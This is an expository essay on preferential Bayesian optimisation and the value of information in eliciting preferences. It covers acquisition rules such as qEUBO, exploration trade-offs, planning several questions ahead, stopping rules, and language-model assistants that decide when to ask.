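A person designing a computer animation of fire may have five settings to adjust, each of which can take any value in a range, so nobody can list every pair of animations. Preferential Bayesian optimisation deals with such problems by learning a utility function f from comparisons. It usually represents beliefs about f as a Gaussian process, which treats the utilities of any group of options as jointly normally distributed, with strong correlations between similar options. Comparing two animations therefore also gives information about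 others like them.

The program needs a rule for scoring possible questions, known as an acquisition function. Astudillo and colleagues proposed qEUBO, which scores a set of q options after n answers by

qEUBO_n(x1, ..., xq) = E_n[max(f(x1), ..., f(xq))]

where E_n is the average over the belief after those answers. This is EUS with accurate picks, so with accurate answers the highest-scoring set is also the best single question. The program finds it without searching the whole range of animations again for the best offer after each possible answer. The limit on the cost of logistic errors, 0.28/γ for pairs, rises to 0.60/γ for sets of four.

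For pairs the rule is called EUBO, and Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, had already shown how to calculate it without sampling. If the two options have expected utilities m1 and m2, with d = m1 − m2, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between their utilities, then

EUBO = m2 + d × Φ(d/s) + s × φ(d/s)

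where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard normal variable. Suppose the best animation so far has an expected utility of 0.7. Pairing it with a similar one at 0.65, with s = 0.1, scores 0.72. Pairing it with an unfamiliar one at 0.5, with s = 0.5, scores 0.82. The unfamiliar animation is probably worse, but it has a better chance of being much better, so it makes the better question.

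Fauvel and Chalk (2021), in *Efficient exploration in binary and preferential Bayesian optimization*, proposed a rule that also compares the current best option with a challenger. It chooses the challenger whose chance of winning is most uncertain, excluding the randomness in the person's answers, which learning cannot remove. Unlike EUBO, the rule does not directly account for how much the person would gain if the challenger won.

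### How qEUBO compares with its rivals

Astudillo and colleagues tested qEUBO on six problems with four to seven adjustable numbers. Three were standard mathematical test functions. The others were the design of a car cab, a problem built from people's preferences among 100 kinds of sushi, and the fire animation. For the animation, they collected 100 comparisons from people, fitted a model to them and used it to simulate further answers. Each run began with a few random questions, followed by 150 chosen by the rule under test. The simulated answers contained moderate logistic errors.

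When each question showed two options, qEUBO gave the best results on every problem except the car cab. It took 7 to 12 seconds to choose each question, compared with 13 to 25 for a rival method designed to gain as much information as possible about where the best option lies. Showing four options at a time instead of two led to a good recommendation in fewer questions. Going from four to six helped less, and less consistently. An earlier study had found little benefit from showing more than two.

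Its closest competitor was qEI, an adaptation of a popular rule called expected improvement. It scores a set by

qEI_n(x1, ..., xq) = E_n[max(0, max(f(x1), ..., f(xq)) − I)]

where I is the highest expected utility of any option the person has already seen. Early on, when I is low, almost any set is likely to beat it, so qEI and qEUBO choose similar questions. Later they can differ a great deal.

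Suppose a designer has an animation worth 0.6 and two untested ones, A and B, each independently worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. Under qEI, comparing A with B scores 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, while comparing A with the existing animation scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the designer would ask about A and B. Under qEUBO, the first comparison scores 0.75 and the second scores 0.8. The second question is better because its answer reveals whether A is an improvement. If the person chooses A over B, both may still be worse than the existing animation.

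Astudillo and colleagues prove that this can matter however many questions the program asks. For pairs drawn from a finite list, and under some technical conditions, the expected shortfall of qEUBO's final recommendation falls to zero faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions. They also construct a problem that meets the same conditions, in which qEI's expected shortfall never drops below some positive amount. In that problem, the value of the program's best option is already known, so qEI never includes it in a question. The answers show how the other options compare with one another, but not whether any of them beats the one the program would recommend. In a simulation where the program started with a good, well-understood option, qEI also stalled, while qEUBO kept improving.

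The trouble comes from using expected improvement with comparisons. When a program can measure utility directly, measuring a well-understood option again is usually a waste. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* that, in that setting, the average loss per trial tends to zero if the program compares new options with the option that has the highest expected utility.

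### When the outcomes are also uncertain

Some choices involve slow experiments as well as unknown preferences. *Multi-attribute Bayesian optimization with interactive preference learning* (Astudillo and Frazier, 2019) gives the example of a cancer patient who cares about a treatment's effectiveness, side effects and cost, all of which doctors can predict only with a slow computer simulation. The paper's method chooses which treatments to simulate by averaging over her possible utility functions, rather than making a plug-in choice, and she then picks from a menu of the simulated treatments. In effect, this builds a recommendation set with a high EUS one simulation at a time.

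Astudillo and Frazier chose their questions to the patient at random. Lin and colleagues choose them with EUBO and allow questions about hypothetical results, so a person can answer many in one sitting without waiting for experiments. But many combinations of results are impossible, and a question about one of them, such as a cheap treatment that always works and has no side effects, would reveal little about the choices a patient will face. The program therefore uses the experiments so far to make a plausible guess at which results are achievable, and picks the best pair of those results to ask about.

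They tested this on four problems, including vehicle safety, with simulated people who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Restricting questions to plausible results worked better than using EUBO on every combination within the known limits. After three rounds of 25 comparisons, alternating with experiments, only a program that knew the true utility function did better. Making all 75 comparisons in one session, after the first experiments, worked about as well and would be more practical, since the person need not stay available throughout.

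### Where the methods stand in 2026

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) describes EUBO as commonly used and notes that the software library BoTorch includes it. EUBO can choose both options in a pair, or just one new option to compare with either the latest option or the best so far.

Newer methods mostly try to improve on it when people make mistakes. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, found an exact formula for the quantity that EUBO approximates, the expected posterior utility (EPU) of a pair when answers contain errors. Their response model adds normally distributed noise to the difference between the two utilities. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the person prefers x1 to x2, the new expected utility of any option x is

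μ(x) + φ(τ)/Φ(τ) × Cov(f(x), f(x1) − f(x2)) / √(Var(f(x1) − f(x2)) + 1)

Here μ(x) is the expected utility of x before the answer, and τ is the expected difference between x1 and x2 divided by the same square root. The answer raises the expected utility of options that tend to be good when x1 is better than x2, and lowers it for those that tend to be bad in that case. The program can therefore calculate the best offer after each answer without simulating answers.

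Wu and Gardner compared their exact rule with EUBO and two others on six test functions. They set the noise so that simulated people chose wrongly in 10% of comparisons among the top 1% of options. The exact rule did best on all but one function and stayed competitive when they raised the error rate to 30%. In a further test with accurate answers, EUBO came slightly closer to the best option, with a shortfall of 0.0182 against 0.0191, because the exact rule still allowed for errors and so avoided comparing options that were close together.

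*Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a variant called IEUBO, which usually beat EUBO when answers contained errors but not when they were accurate. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) instead estimates how small a difference in utility must be for the person to be indifferent. Its total shortfall was 21% to 70% lower than EUBO's on three test functions over a range of error rates.

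Problems with many numerical settings remain difficult because there are too many combinations to search. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that look for improvements near a promising option. One searches a small region around the option and changes the region's size as it learns, while two others estimate the direction in which utility increases. These methods often had lower total losses over all the options they tried than methods that search the whole range, especially on complex problems with many settings. Searching the whole range remained competitive on smoother problems with fewer settings.

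For some tasks the choice of rule may matter little. *LILO* (2025) tested a program that learns from feedback in ordinary language, and compared several rules for choosing what to ask about. qEUBO did slightly better than the others, but the differences were not substantial.

The form of the answer may matter more. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) proves that for common kinds of Gaussian process, the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal option grows no faster than the number of numerical ratings. Comparisons could still take several times as many questions in practice, because the result only concerns rates of growth. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of answering with 360 people, who judged text summaries and colour adjustments to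 images. It recommends having people rank several options at once and indicate how far apart they are, because ratings can drift and a single comparison gives little information. Ranking four options without ties has 24 possible results, while naming a favourite has only four, so the best four options to recommend may not be the best four to ask someone to rank.

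## When using the best guess and learning more conflict

A seller who can offer x1 and x4 together both gives the buyer what she wants and learns her type. If he can offer only one laptop at a time and she uses whatever he offers, he may have to choose between offering his best guess and learning more about her type. If he can ask several questions before deciding, the question that would be best if he could ask only one may also be the wrong one to ask first.

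### Lending one laptop at a time

Suppose the shop lends laptops by the month. A customer who is equally likely to be an editor or a traveller borrows one laptop each month for two months. After the first month, she tells the seller only whether that laptop's utility to her was above 0.8.

For the first month alone, x2 is the better loan, with an expected utility of 0.55 against 0.525 for x1. But neither type values x2 above 0.8, so her report on it will not tell him which type she is. If he lends x2 in both months, the expected total is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. If he lends x1 first, an editor reports a utility above 0.8 and a traveller does not, so he can lend her favourite in the second month. The expected total is then 0.525 + 1 = 1.525, because the 0.45 gained in the second month outweighs the 0.025 lost in the first.

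The second month may matter less than the first, for example because she might not come back. If it has weight δ, lending x1 first is better when

0.525 + δ × 1 > 0.55 + δ × 0.55

or when δ is above 0.025 / 0.45 = 1/18. The seller should therefore try x1 even if there is only a 6% chance that she will return. If one report in ten is wrong, the second month is worth 0.905 instead of 1, and δ must be above about 0.07.

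The conflict depends on what she reports. If she instead said whether the laptop's utility was above 0.55, her report on x2 would reveal her type, because x2 is worth 0.6 to an editor and 0.5 to a traveller. The seller could then lend x2 first and expect 1.55 in total. The conflict also disappears when the probability that she is an editor is above 0.53, because x1 is then the best laptop for the first month as well as the more informative one.

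### Learning one's own tastes by trial

People who are unsure of their own tastes face the same choice. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe trying different products as an investment in information. The more a consumer experiments early on, the sooner she learns her utility function.

Houlding works this out for the shopper who has never eaten a banana. An apple is worth 1 to her. A banana is worth 0 with probability p and 2 otherwise, and eating one settles which. If she eats apples at all of her next n lunches, she gets n. If she starts with a banana and then eats whichever fruit she prefers, she can expect

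p × (n − 1) + 2 × (1 − p) × n

This is more than n when p is below n/(n + 1). For a single lunch, she should try the banana only if she thinks she will probably like it. If she is 90% sure she will dislike it, the two plans are equally good over nine lunches, and trying the banana is better over ten or more.

If she is going to try a banana, she should do so at the first lunch. She learns nothing about bananas by eating apples, so waiting only leaves her fewer lunches at which to use what she finds out. Houlding shows more generally that information cannot become more valuable by arriving later in a series of decisions.

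A single trial may also mislead her, since the banana might be unripe. In another of Houlding's examples there are three lunches, and a banana is worth 1.5 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 otherwise. Each banana she eats gives her the right impression 70% of the time. The enjoyment she can expect from the first banana is 0.9, less than the 1 she would get from an apple. The information is worth a further 0.121, which brings the total to 1.021, so she should try it. (Houlding prints 0.1005 for the value of the information, which also favours the banana.)

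Cyert and DeGroot suggested a signal from which a person learns only whether something was better or worse than she expected. Houlding applies it to a manufacturer who, over three periods, can keep an unreliable machine or replace it. Replacing it means a loss of 0.5 for each remaining period. She does not know how much the breakdowns will bother her, but expects to lose about 0.51 per period if she keeps it. Replacing it immediately, for a total loss of 1.5, therefore looks slightly better than keeping it throughout. But her expected loss is only about 1.4 if she keeps it for one period and then replaces it only if that period was worse than she expected.

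Houlding argues that the prospect of learning should not change a person's first choice if what she learns does not depend on that choice. For example, if the customer will reveal her type after a month whichever laptop she borrows, the seller should lend x2, the best laptop for that month. Cyert and DeGroot wrote that the prospect of learning should change the first choice even then.

This is right only if the first choice leaves the second one open. Suppose the seller can also offer a two-month contract for x2, with a discount worth 0.1 to the customer. The contract is worth 1.20, which is better than two monthly loans of x2 if he will learn nothing. But if he will learn her type after a month whichever he offers, monthly loans are worth 1.55 and he should not offer the contract. The prospect of learning then changes his first choice, even though that choice doesn't affect what he learns.

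Some evidence suggests that shoppers think ahead in this way. Houlding reports a study by Erdem and Keane of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers considered what they would learn from a purchase described their choices slightly better than one in which they maximised immediate utility. However, the model treated shoppers as unsure about the detergents' qualities, not about how much they valued those qualities.

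### Trial aversion

Some people avoid unfamiliar food because they might not like it. Houlding calls this trial aversion and distinguishes it from ordinary risk aversion, which concerns uncertain results. The shopper knows she will get a banana if she chooses one, and is uncertain only about how much she will enjoy it.

The definition represents her state of mind by a number, θ. She is trial averse towards an option r if

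u(r | average θ) > average of u(r | θ)

In Houlding's example, θ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. An apple always has utility 1, and a banana has the same utility when θ is 2. If the utility of a banana is θ − 1, its average is also 1 and the person is trial neutral. If it is 1 + ln(θ/2), the possible values are about 0.31, 1 and 1.41, which average 0.90, so she is trial averse and should choose the apple. If it is e^θ − e² + 1, the average is 3.7 and she is trial seeking.

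This definition has a weakness: it depends on how we number the states of mind. If we label them 0.31, 1 and 1.41 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the trial-averse shopper's utility for a banana is simply θ. She is now trial neutral, although nothing about her has changed. Risk aversion about money does not have this problem, because pounds are a scale independent of her preferences. Trial aversion is therefore clearest when θ measures something with its own units, such as how many spoonfuls of sugar she likes in her tea. The average of 0.90 already includes trial aversion, so it is not a reason to mark the banana down further.

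Even a trial-averse shopper should experiment if she has enough time to benefit from what she learns. With two lunches ahead, she can eat a banana at the first and have another only if θ turns out to be 3. Her expected total utility is then 0.90 + 1.14 = 2.04, compared with 2 from eating two apples.

Houlding doubts that people are generally trial averse, since they often order meals they have never tasted, but hypothesizes that trial aversion may increase with age. Older people might also try fewer new things because they have already tried more of them, or because they have less time left to enjoy what they discover.

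### When no single question is worth asking

The benefit of learning can also come late when the seller only asks questions and the buyer uses nothing until the end. Suppose the seller can give the buyer either a docking station or a voucher. The docking station links her work computer to her home computer, but only if both are Macs or neither is. It is worth 1 to her if it works and −1 if it doesn't, because she then has to return it. The voucher is worth 0.1. Each computer is a Mac with probability 1/2, independently of the other.

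Without asking anything, the seller should give her the voucher, since the docking station has an expected utility of 0. If he asks about her work computer, the chance of a match is still 1/2 whatever she says, so he should still give her the voucher. The same is true if he asks only about her home computer. Each question therefore has an expected value of information (EVOI) of 0. But if he asks both, he can give her the docking station when the computers match and the voucher when they do not:

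0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.45

A myopic seller, who looks only one question ahead, would never find this out. If each question had even a tiny cost, he would ask neither.

Asking whenever a question is free would not solve the problem. Suppose he has time for two questions and could also ask which of two vouchers she prefers, which would raise the voucher's value from 0.1 to 0.15. This is the only question with a positive EVOI, so he asks it first. He then has time for only one question about her computers, which is worthless on its own. He ends up with 0.15, when using both questions on the computers would have given him 0.55.

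Looking two questions ahead would help here. It would fail if the docking station linked three computers and worked only when an even number of them were Macs, because the chance that it works would still be 1/2 after any two answers.

Houlding describes a similar problem involving both facts and tastes. In the laptop example, suppose x1 and x4 are in two unmarked boxes and the seller must hand one over. Learning only which laptop is in which box does not help him, and neither does learning only whether the customer is an editor or a traveller. Learning both raises the expected utility from 0.525 to 1. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) describes the same difficulty for programs that choose which facts to collect before making a prediction. A rule that looks one step ahead cannot account for how a fact might combine with others not yet collected.

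The seller with the docking station could avoid stopping too early by asking which gift the customer would prefer. If she knows the answer, this question is worth 0.45. More generally, suppose x is the best offer so far and some possible buyers prefer y. If buyers answer accurately, asking them to compare x with y always has a positive EVOI, because the seller can give y to those who choose it and x to everyone else. A myopic seller who can ask for a comparison of any two products will therefore not stop while a useful question remains. The risk of stopping too early is greatest when he must ask about separate facts, perhaps because the customer does not know enough about the products to compare them.

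A bookseller can still ask his questions in the wrong order. Suppose he has four equally likely types of reader. Two types each love a different crime novel, worth 1 to them, and the other two each love a different romance, worth 0.9. Readers get nothing from the other three novels. The shop also has a crime anthology and a romance anthology, each worth 0.4 to both types who like that genre. Readers with no preference answer at random.

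If the bookseller can ask only one question, he should ask the reader to compare the two crime novels, which gives an expected utility of 0.5. Comparing the anthologies gives only 0.475. If he can ask two questions, he should start with the anthologies. The first answer reveals the genre and the second reveals the novel, which gives an expected utility of 0.95. If he starts with the crime novels, he can reach only 0.725.

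### Increasing returns to information

Economists have studied a more general version of this problem since Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2000) explain in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* that free information never has a negative value, so if a larger amount is useful, the value must at some point rise faster than it did at the start.

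The laptop seller faces increasing returns of this kind when he is 80% sure that a buyer is an editor. The value of asking whether she prefers x1 or x4 depends on how often buyers answer correctly:

| Share of answers that are correct | EVOI |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.008 |
| 90% | 0.095 |
| 100% | 0.19 |

Below about 78%, he is still sure enough that she is an editor to offer x1, even after the answer "x4". Whitmeyer (2024) gives the general reason in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. When only finitely many options are worthwhile, each is best over a range of beliefs, and evidence that keeps a person's beliefs within that range is worthless.

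Whitmeyer also shows that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information. Suppose the seller can ask a question that has a 10% chance of revealing the buyer's type and otherwise tells him nothing. This question reduces his entropy by about 0.07 bits on average and is worth 0.019. A question whose answers are right 69% of the time reduces entropy by about the same amount but is worth nothing. Whitmeyer proves that if the seller could always choose the most useful evidence containing a given amount of information, marginal returns would never increase and even a small amount would have some value. If he always got the least useful evidence instead, the first small amount would almost always be worthless.

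Radner and Stiglitz assumed a finite number of possible states and signals. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives more general conditions, and *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* identifies a property of the evidence that makes the first small amount of it worthless whatever the person's preferences. For a seller, the practical difference is between weak hints and occasional decisive answers. He can safely ignore a weak hint only if he will not be able to combine it with others.

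### Planning a whole series of questions

To value a question properly, the seller has to consider what he could ask next. Boutilier did this in a 2002 paper by treating the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice by someone who cannot see the true state of the world. The hidden state is the person's utility function, which stays the same throughout. At each step, the program either asks a question, which carries a penalty, or makes a final decision, which ends the process.

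The program cannot observe the utility function, so it bases each step on its current belief, P. After an answer r to question q, Bayes' rule gives a new belief, P_r. The value of a belief is the higher of these two quantities:

- Decide now: max over d of EU(d, P)
- Ask first: max over q of [−c(q) + γ × Σ P(r | q) × V(P_r)]

Here d is a decision, c(q) is the cost of asking question q, the sum is over the possible answers, and γ is a discount factor for delay. V appears on both sides of the definition because the program may ask another question after receiving the answer. A myopic program replaces V(P_r) with the value of the best decision it could make immediately after the answer.

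We can apply this to the docking station by working backward, with a cost of 0.05 per question and no discounting. After one answer, asking the second question is worth 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50, compared with 0.10 for giving the voucher. Asking the first question is therefore worth 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, which is also more than 0.10, so the seller should ask both. A myopic seller would value the first question at 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 and give the voucher at once.

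The same method works for the monthly loans, except that each loan provides both utility and information. With n months left, the value of the seller's belief is

V_n(P) = max over x of [EU(x, P) + δ × Σ P(r | x) × V_(n−1)(P_r)]

where r is the customer's report on laptop x and V_0 is 0.

Boutilier gives an example with seven outcomes in which a myopic program asks no questions. The first six outcomes form a ring. The person loves two neighbours in the ring, worth about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, worth about 0.05 each, but the program is not told which two she loves. The seventh outcome is worth about 0.75. The program can choose the seventh outcome for certain or a fifty-fifty gamble between any two neighbours in the ring. It can ask about only one outcome at a time.

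If it learns that she loves the first outcome, it still does not know which neighbour she also loves, so the best gamble is worth about 0.725. This is less than 0.75, so no single answer would change its choice. But two or three accurate answers identify both outcomes and allow it to choose a gamble worth 0.95. On average this takes 2.67 questions. At a cost of 0.02 each, they still leave a gain of about 0.15. (If she could compare a gamble directly with the seventh outcome, that question would be worth 0.033, and even a myopic program would ask it.)

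Finding the best plan is hard because the program needs a value for every belief it might reach. If the letting agent with 187 flats asks about a pair of flats each time, there are about 42 trillion possible sequences of three questions and their answers. Boutilier's problem is even larger, because the utilities and the probabilities in the standard gambles he uses as questions can take any value between 0 and 1. His program therefore fitted a quadratic formula in advance to approximate the value of asking each kind of question.

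This worked reasonably well on problems with up to 20 outcomes and on an auction with 81 possible combinations of bids. For a problem with only four outcomes and six decisions, fitting the formulas took more than three hours on a computer of the time. The program could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second, and could start from any prior without refitting the formulas. But it often got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions because its approximations were crude.

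Sellers can also plan ahead without a prior. Benabbou and Perny's *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* presents a method that works backward through a series of decisions and uses minimax regret to determine when it needs to ask about the person's utilities.

### Thompson sampling and the knowledge gradient

Thompson sampling balances using the best guess and learning more with much less computation. The seller draws one utility function at random from his current belief and lends the customer the laptop that would be best if that function were hers. After she reports back, he updates his belief and draws again. He experiments less often as he becomes more confident of her type.

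In the two-month example, he picks a type at random, editor or traveller with equal probability, and lends x1 or x4 accordingly. Either loan reveals her type, so he expects 1.525, the same as under the best plan. If one report in ten is wrong, he expects about 1.35, compared with 1.10 from lending x2 twice and 1.43 from the best plan. He falls short of the best plan because he sometimes lends the less suitable laptop in the second month, when he can no longer use what he learns.

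Thompson sampling ignores how much time is left. It would lend x1 or x4 even to a customer borrowing for a single month, although x2 has a higher expected utility. It also never tries an option that is best under none of the possible utility functions, however informative that option is. Suppose customers report nothing, but the shop has an old laptop that records how it is used. The laptop is worth 0.4 to either type of customer, and lending it reveals the customer's type. Lending it first yields 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, but Thompson sampling never lends it and yields only 1.05.

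Drawing one utility function and treating it as true is less suited to choosing questions before a final decision, because the seller then has no reason to ask anything. He can instead draw two utility functions and ask the person to compare the best option under each.

The knowledge gradient takes account of the time left, but assumes that learning will stop after the next observation. If m months remain after this one, it scores laptop x by

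EU(x) + m × EVOI(x)

Here EVOI(x) is the value of the customer's report on x. In the two-month example, x1 scores 0.525 + 0.45 = 0.975 and x2 scores 0.55, so the seller lends x1. This scoring is exactly right for two months because only one loan remains after the report.

With more time, the knowledge gradient can undervalue a trial. For the shopper with three lunches and unreliable impressions of bananas, it gives the first banana a score of 0.9 + 2 × 0.05 = 1, the same as an apple. The banana is actually worth 1.021, because a second one could correct a mistaken first impression. When the seller is only asking questions, the knowledge gradient ranks them by EVOI, so it scores both questions about the customer's computers at 0.

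Myopic rules can still find the best option eventually, and qEUBO has been proven to do so under certain conditions. But a buyer who will answer only three questions may leave long before that happens.

### Does looking further ahead help in practice?

Programs can also plan by simulation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, use Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used by the Go program AlphaGo. Before each question, their program simulates many possible continuations of the conversation, concentrating on those that have looked promising so far. It then asks the question that led to the best average result in the simulations.

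They tested it on simulated people choosing among six to ten options. On average, it left less uncertainty about a person's preferences than six simpler rules did, and in most settings its advantage grew as the number of questions rose from two to eight. The program was designed to reduce uncertainty, and the tests measured how well it did that, not how much people would have liked its recommendations. As the example of the grey laptops showed, reducing uncertainty may not improve the final choice.

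In other settings, the choice of question seems to matter little. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that could ask a simulated user five questions about how to explain an answer, from 15 possible topics. They compared four ways of choosing questions with choosing at random. On a five-point scale, the average ratings of the explanations differed by at most 0.04 between the four methods, and the best beat random choice by only about 0.01.

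Their explanation is that each answer also helps to predict many others. A user who rejects a conversational tone, for example, probably wants formal definitions. The docking station is the opposite case, because neither answer is useful without the other. All the rules in this comparison looked only one question ahead, so Bose and colleagues leave open whether planning further ahead would do better. They expect it to matter more when the assistant can ask fewer questions or knows less about which preferences tend to occur together.

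Bose and colleagues also trained a language model by reinforcement learning to choose its questions. This can in principle teach a model to plan, because the reward depends on the final explanation. But the trained model achieved 55% to 76% of the improvement possible with full knowledge of the user's preferences, compared with 77% to 87% for their method. On mathematics problems, the trained model asked every user the same questions, whatever they answered. Bose and colleagues blame the training signal, which did not show the model which questions had helped.

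*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) examined the value of looking ahead in games of Twenty Questions about animals. At various points in the game, GPT-5 proposed four questions and simulated how the game might continue after each. The question that would reveal the most right away sometimes differed from the one that would reveal the most over the next two to five questions, but the two were the same more often later in the game. If conversations about preferences follow the same pattern, a seller with limited computing time should use most of it to plan his first few questions.

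## Deciding whether to act, ask or leave the choice to the person

However carefully a seller plans his questions, at some point he has to stop and make an offer. The usual rule is to find the question whose EVOI exceeds its cost by the most, and to ask it if

EVOI(q) − c(q) > 0

Here c(q) is the cost of answering question q, on the same scale as the utilities. If no question passes this test, the seller makes his best offer. Otherwise he asks, updates his belief and applies the rule again. He does not need to learn all of the buyer's utilities. As Boutilier points out, some concern outcomes that cannot occur, and others affect the decision too little to be worth asking about.

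Suppose each question costs 0.02 and one answer in ten is wrong. At even odds, asking about x1 and x4 is worth 0.355, so the seller asks. If the buyer says "x1", the seller becomes 90% sure that she is an editor. Asking again would change his offer only if she now said "x4". That answer has a probability of 0.18 and would return him to even odds, where x2 is better than x1 by 0.025. The second question is therefore worth 0.18 × 0.025 = 0.0045, which is less than its cost, so he offers x1.

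Because the rule is myopic, it can stop too early, as it does here. A seller who would ask a third time if the first two answers conflicted could expect 0.950 after the deduction for the extra questions. But if his probabilities are right, the rule never does worse on average than making an offer at once, because he asks a question only when the expected gain from its answer outweighs the deduction for asking, even if he asks nothing further.

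### Other rules for stopping

The simplest alternative is to ask everyone the same number of questions. A shop that always asks three will waste some buyers' time and stop too soon with others whose answers conflict.

With a confidence threshold, the number of questions depends on the answers. The seller keeps asking until the probability of the buyer's most likely type passes some level, such as 0.8. But the threshold doesn't account for how much there is to gain from knowing the buyer's type, which depends on what is in stock.

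Chajewska and colleagues instead have the seller stop asking questions once the expected loss, which is the expected regret of the current recommendation, falls below a threshold. No question can be worth more than the expected loss, so the seller gives up little by stopping then.

The three measures can disagree, as these four situations show. The last column assumes that the buyer, when asked about her type, answers wrongly one time in ten.

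| Belief and stock | Probability of the likelier type | Expected loss | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, all four laptops | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.355 |
| Even odds, only x2 and x3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 90% editor, all four laptops | 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.0045 |
| 90% editor, only x2 and x3 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 |

Under the EVOI rule, the system asks only in the first situation if a question reduces utility by 0.05. Under a confidence threshold of 0.8, it also asks in the second, where the stakes are low. Under an expected-loss threshold of 0.08, it asks in the first and third.

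The expected-loss rule does not depend on whether any available question would help. If a buyer doesn't understand the specifications, the expected loss stays high and the seller keeps asking. But the rule would also keep the seller from stopping too soon with the customer who might want a docking station. Each question about her computers is useless on its own, but the expected loss of giving her the voucher is 0.45, so the seller would keep asking.

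### The prenatal-testing experiment

Chajewska and colleagues tried their rule on the choice of a prenatal test. To estimate the expected loss, their program draws utility functions from its current probability distribution, finds the best strategy for each, and averages how much worse the current recommendation is than that strategy. If this average is above the threshold, the program asks the standard-gamble question with the highest EVOI.

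The gamble could offer any probability p of the best outcome, but the program needs to check only a few values, because Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable p is always one at which two strategies are equally good. A question helps by separating the utilities that favour one strategy from those that favour another, and the boundary between them lies at such a p.

Chajewska and colleagues used the utility functions of 51 pregnant women considering prenatal diagnosis, which had been collected for an earlier study. They split the women into five groups, estimated the prior from four and tested the program on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. They ran the test separately for each maternal age, because age affects the risk of a chromosomal abnormality. The model had 108 outcomes. The ranges below are across maternal ages, and utilities run from 0 to 1.

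| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Fewest and most questions | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
| Average loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

These are very few questions for a decision with so many outcomes. They were also fairly easy. People are most likely to make mistakes when p is close to the value at which they are indifferent, and in the first question p was on average 0.41 away from that value. The program usually overestimated the loss, so it tended to ask too many questions.

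But a limit on the expected loss does not protect every patient. With the looser threshold, the average loss was small, but at least one woman would have received a recommendation with a utility 0.28 below that of her best option. The test was also easier than a real interview, because the program took its answers from recorded utilities and did not have to handle answers from confused or tired patients. The database was so small that Chajewska and colleagues had to use a simple prior, which treated a woman's utilities for different outcomes as independent.

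### Assistants that estimate the value of their own questions

A person who asks a software assistant to book a flight to London may not mention her budget or how she feels about layovers. The assistant can guess or ask, but nobody has given it a prior over her preferences. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model supply the missing probabilities itself. At each turn, the assistant works as follows:

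1. The model lists how probable it considers each thing the user might want.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of possible answers.
3. For each question, it predicts how a user with each possible aim would answer.
4. It adds each possible answer to the conversation in turn and estimates the probabilities again.
5. The program calculates each question's EVOI from these estimates and subtracts the cost of asking.
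6. It asks the best question if the result is positive, and otherwise acts.

They tested this on four tasks with two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. In the first, the assistant had to identify one of 100 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. In the second, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases, starting from a real conversation between a doctor and a patient. A correct diagnosis was worth 10, and identifying the animal correctly was worth 1. In the third, it saw which flights a user had chosen in five earlier rounds and had to predict her choice among three new ones. The fourth was an online shopping task from which Dong and colleagues had removed details such as size and colour.

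Two conversations illustrate why stakes matter. In both, the assistant used the EVOI rule with a penalty of 0.05 per question. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, although its confidence was only 55%. Waiting for 90% confidence would have taken 17 questions and led to the same guess. In the medical case, confidence reached 90% after nine questions, but the diagnosis at that point was wrong. The assistant continued to question 13 and changed the diagnosis.

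Dong and colleagues compared their method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model choose when to act, and using a confidence threshold. They report that their method equalled or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even after they tuned the number of questions and the threshold for each condition. That count is somewhat generous, because their detailed results include several narrow losses. For example, with GPT-4.1 and a question penalty of 0.01, the method scored 14.14 on the animal and medical tasks combined, while asking 20 questions about each animal and 10 about each disease scored 14.40. The method still came close with far fewer questions and needed no tuning.

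It did worse when questions were expensive. These are the combined scores for Gemini-2.5-Flash on the same two tasks:

| Cost per question | EVOI rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When asking had a cost of 0.20, the best alternative to the EVOI rule was never to ask. The rule should do at least as well on average if the model's probabilities are accurate, so the model was probably overestimating the value of its questions.

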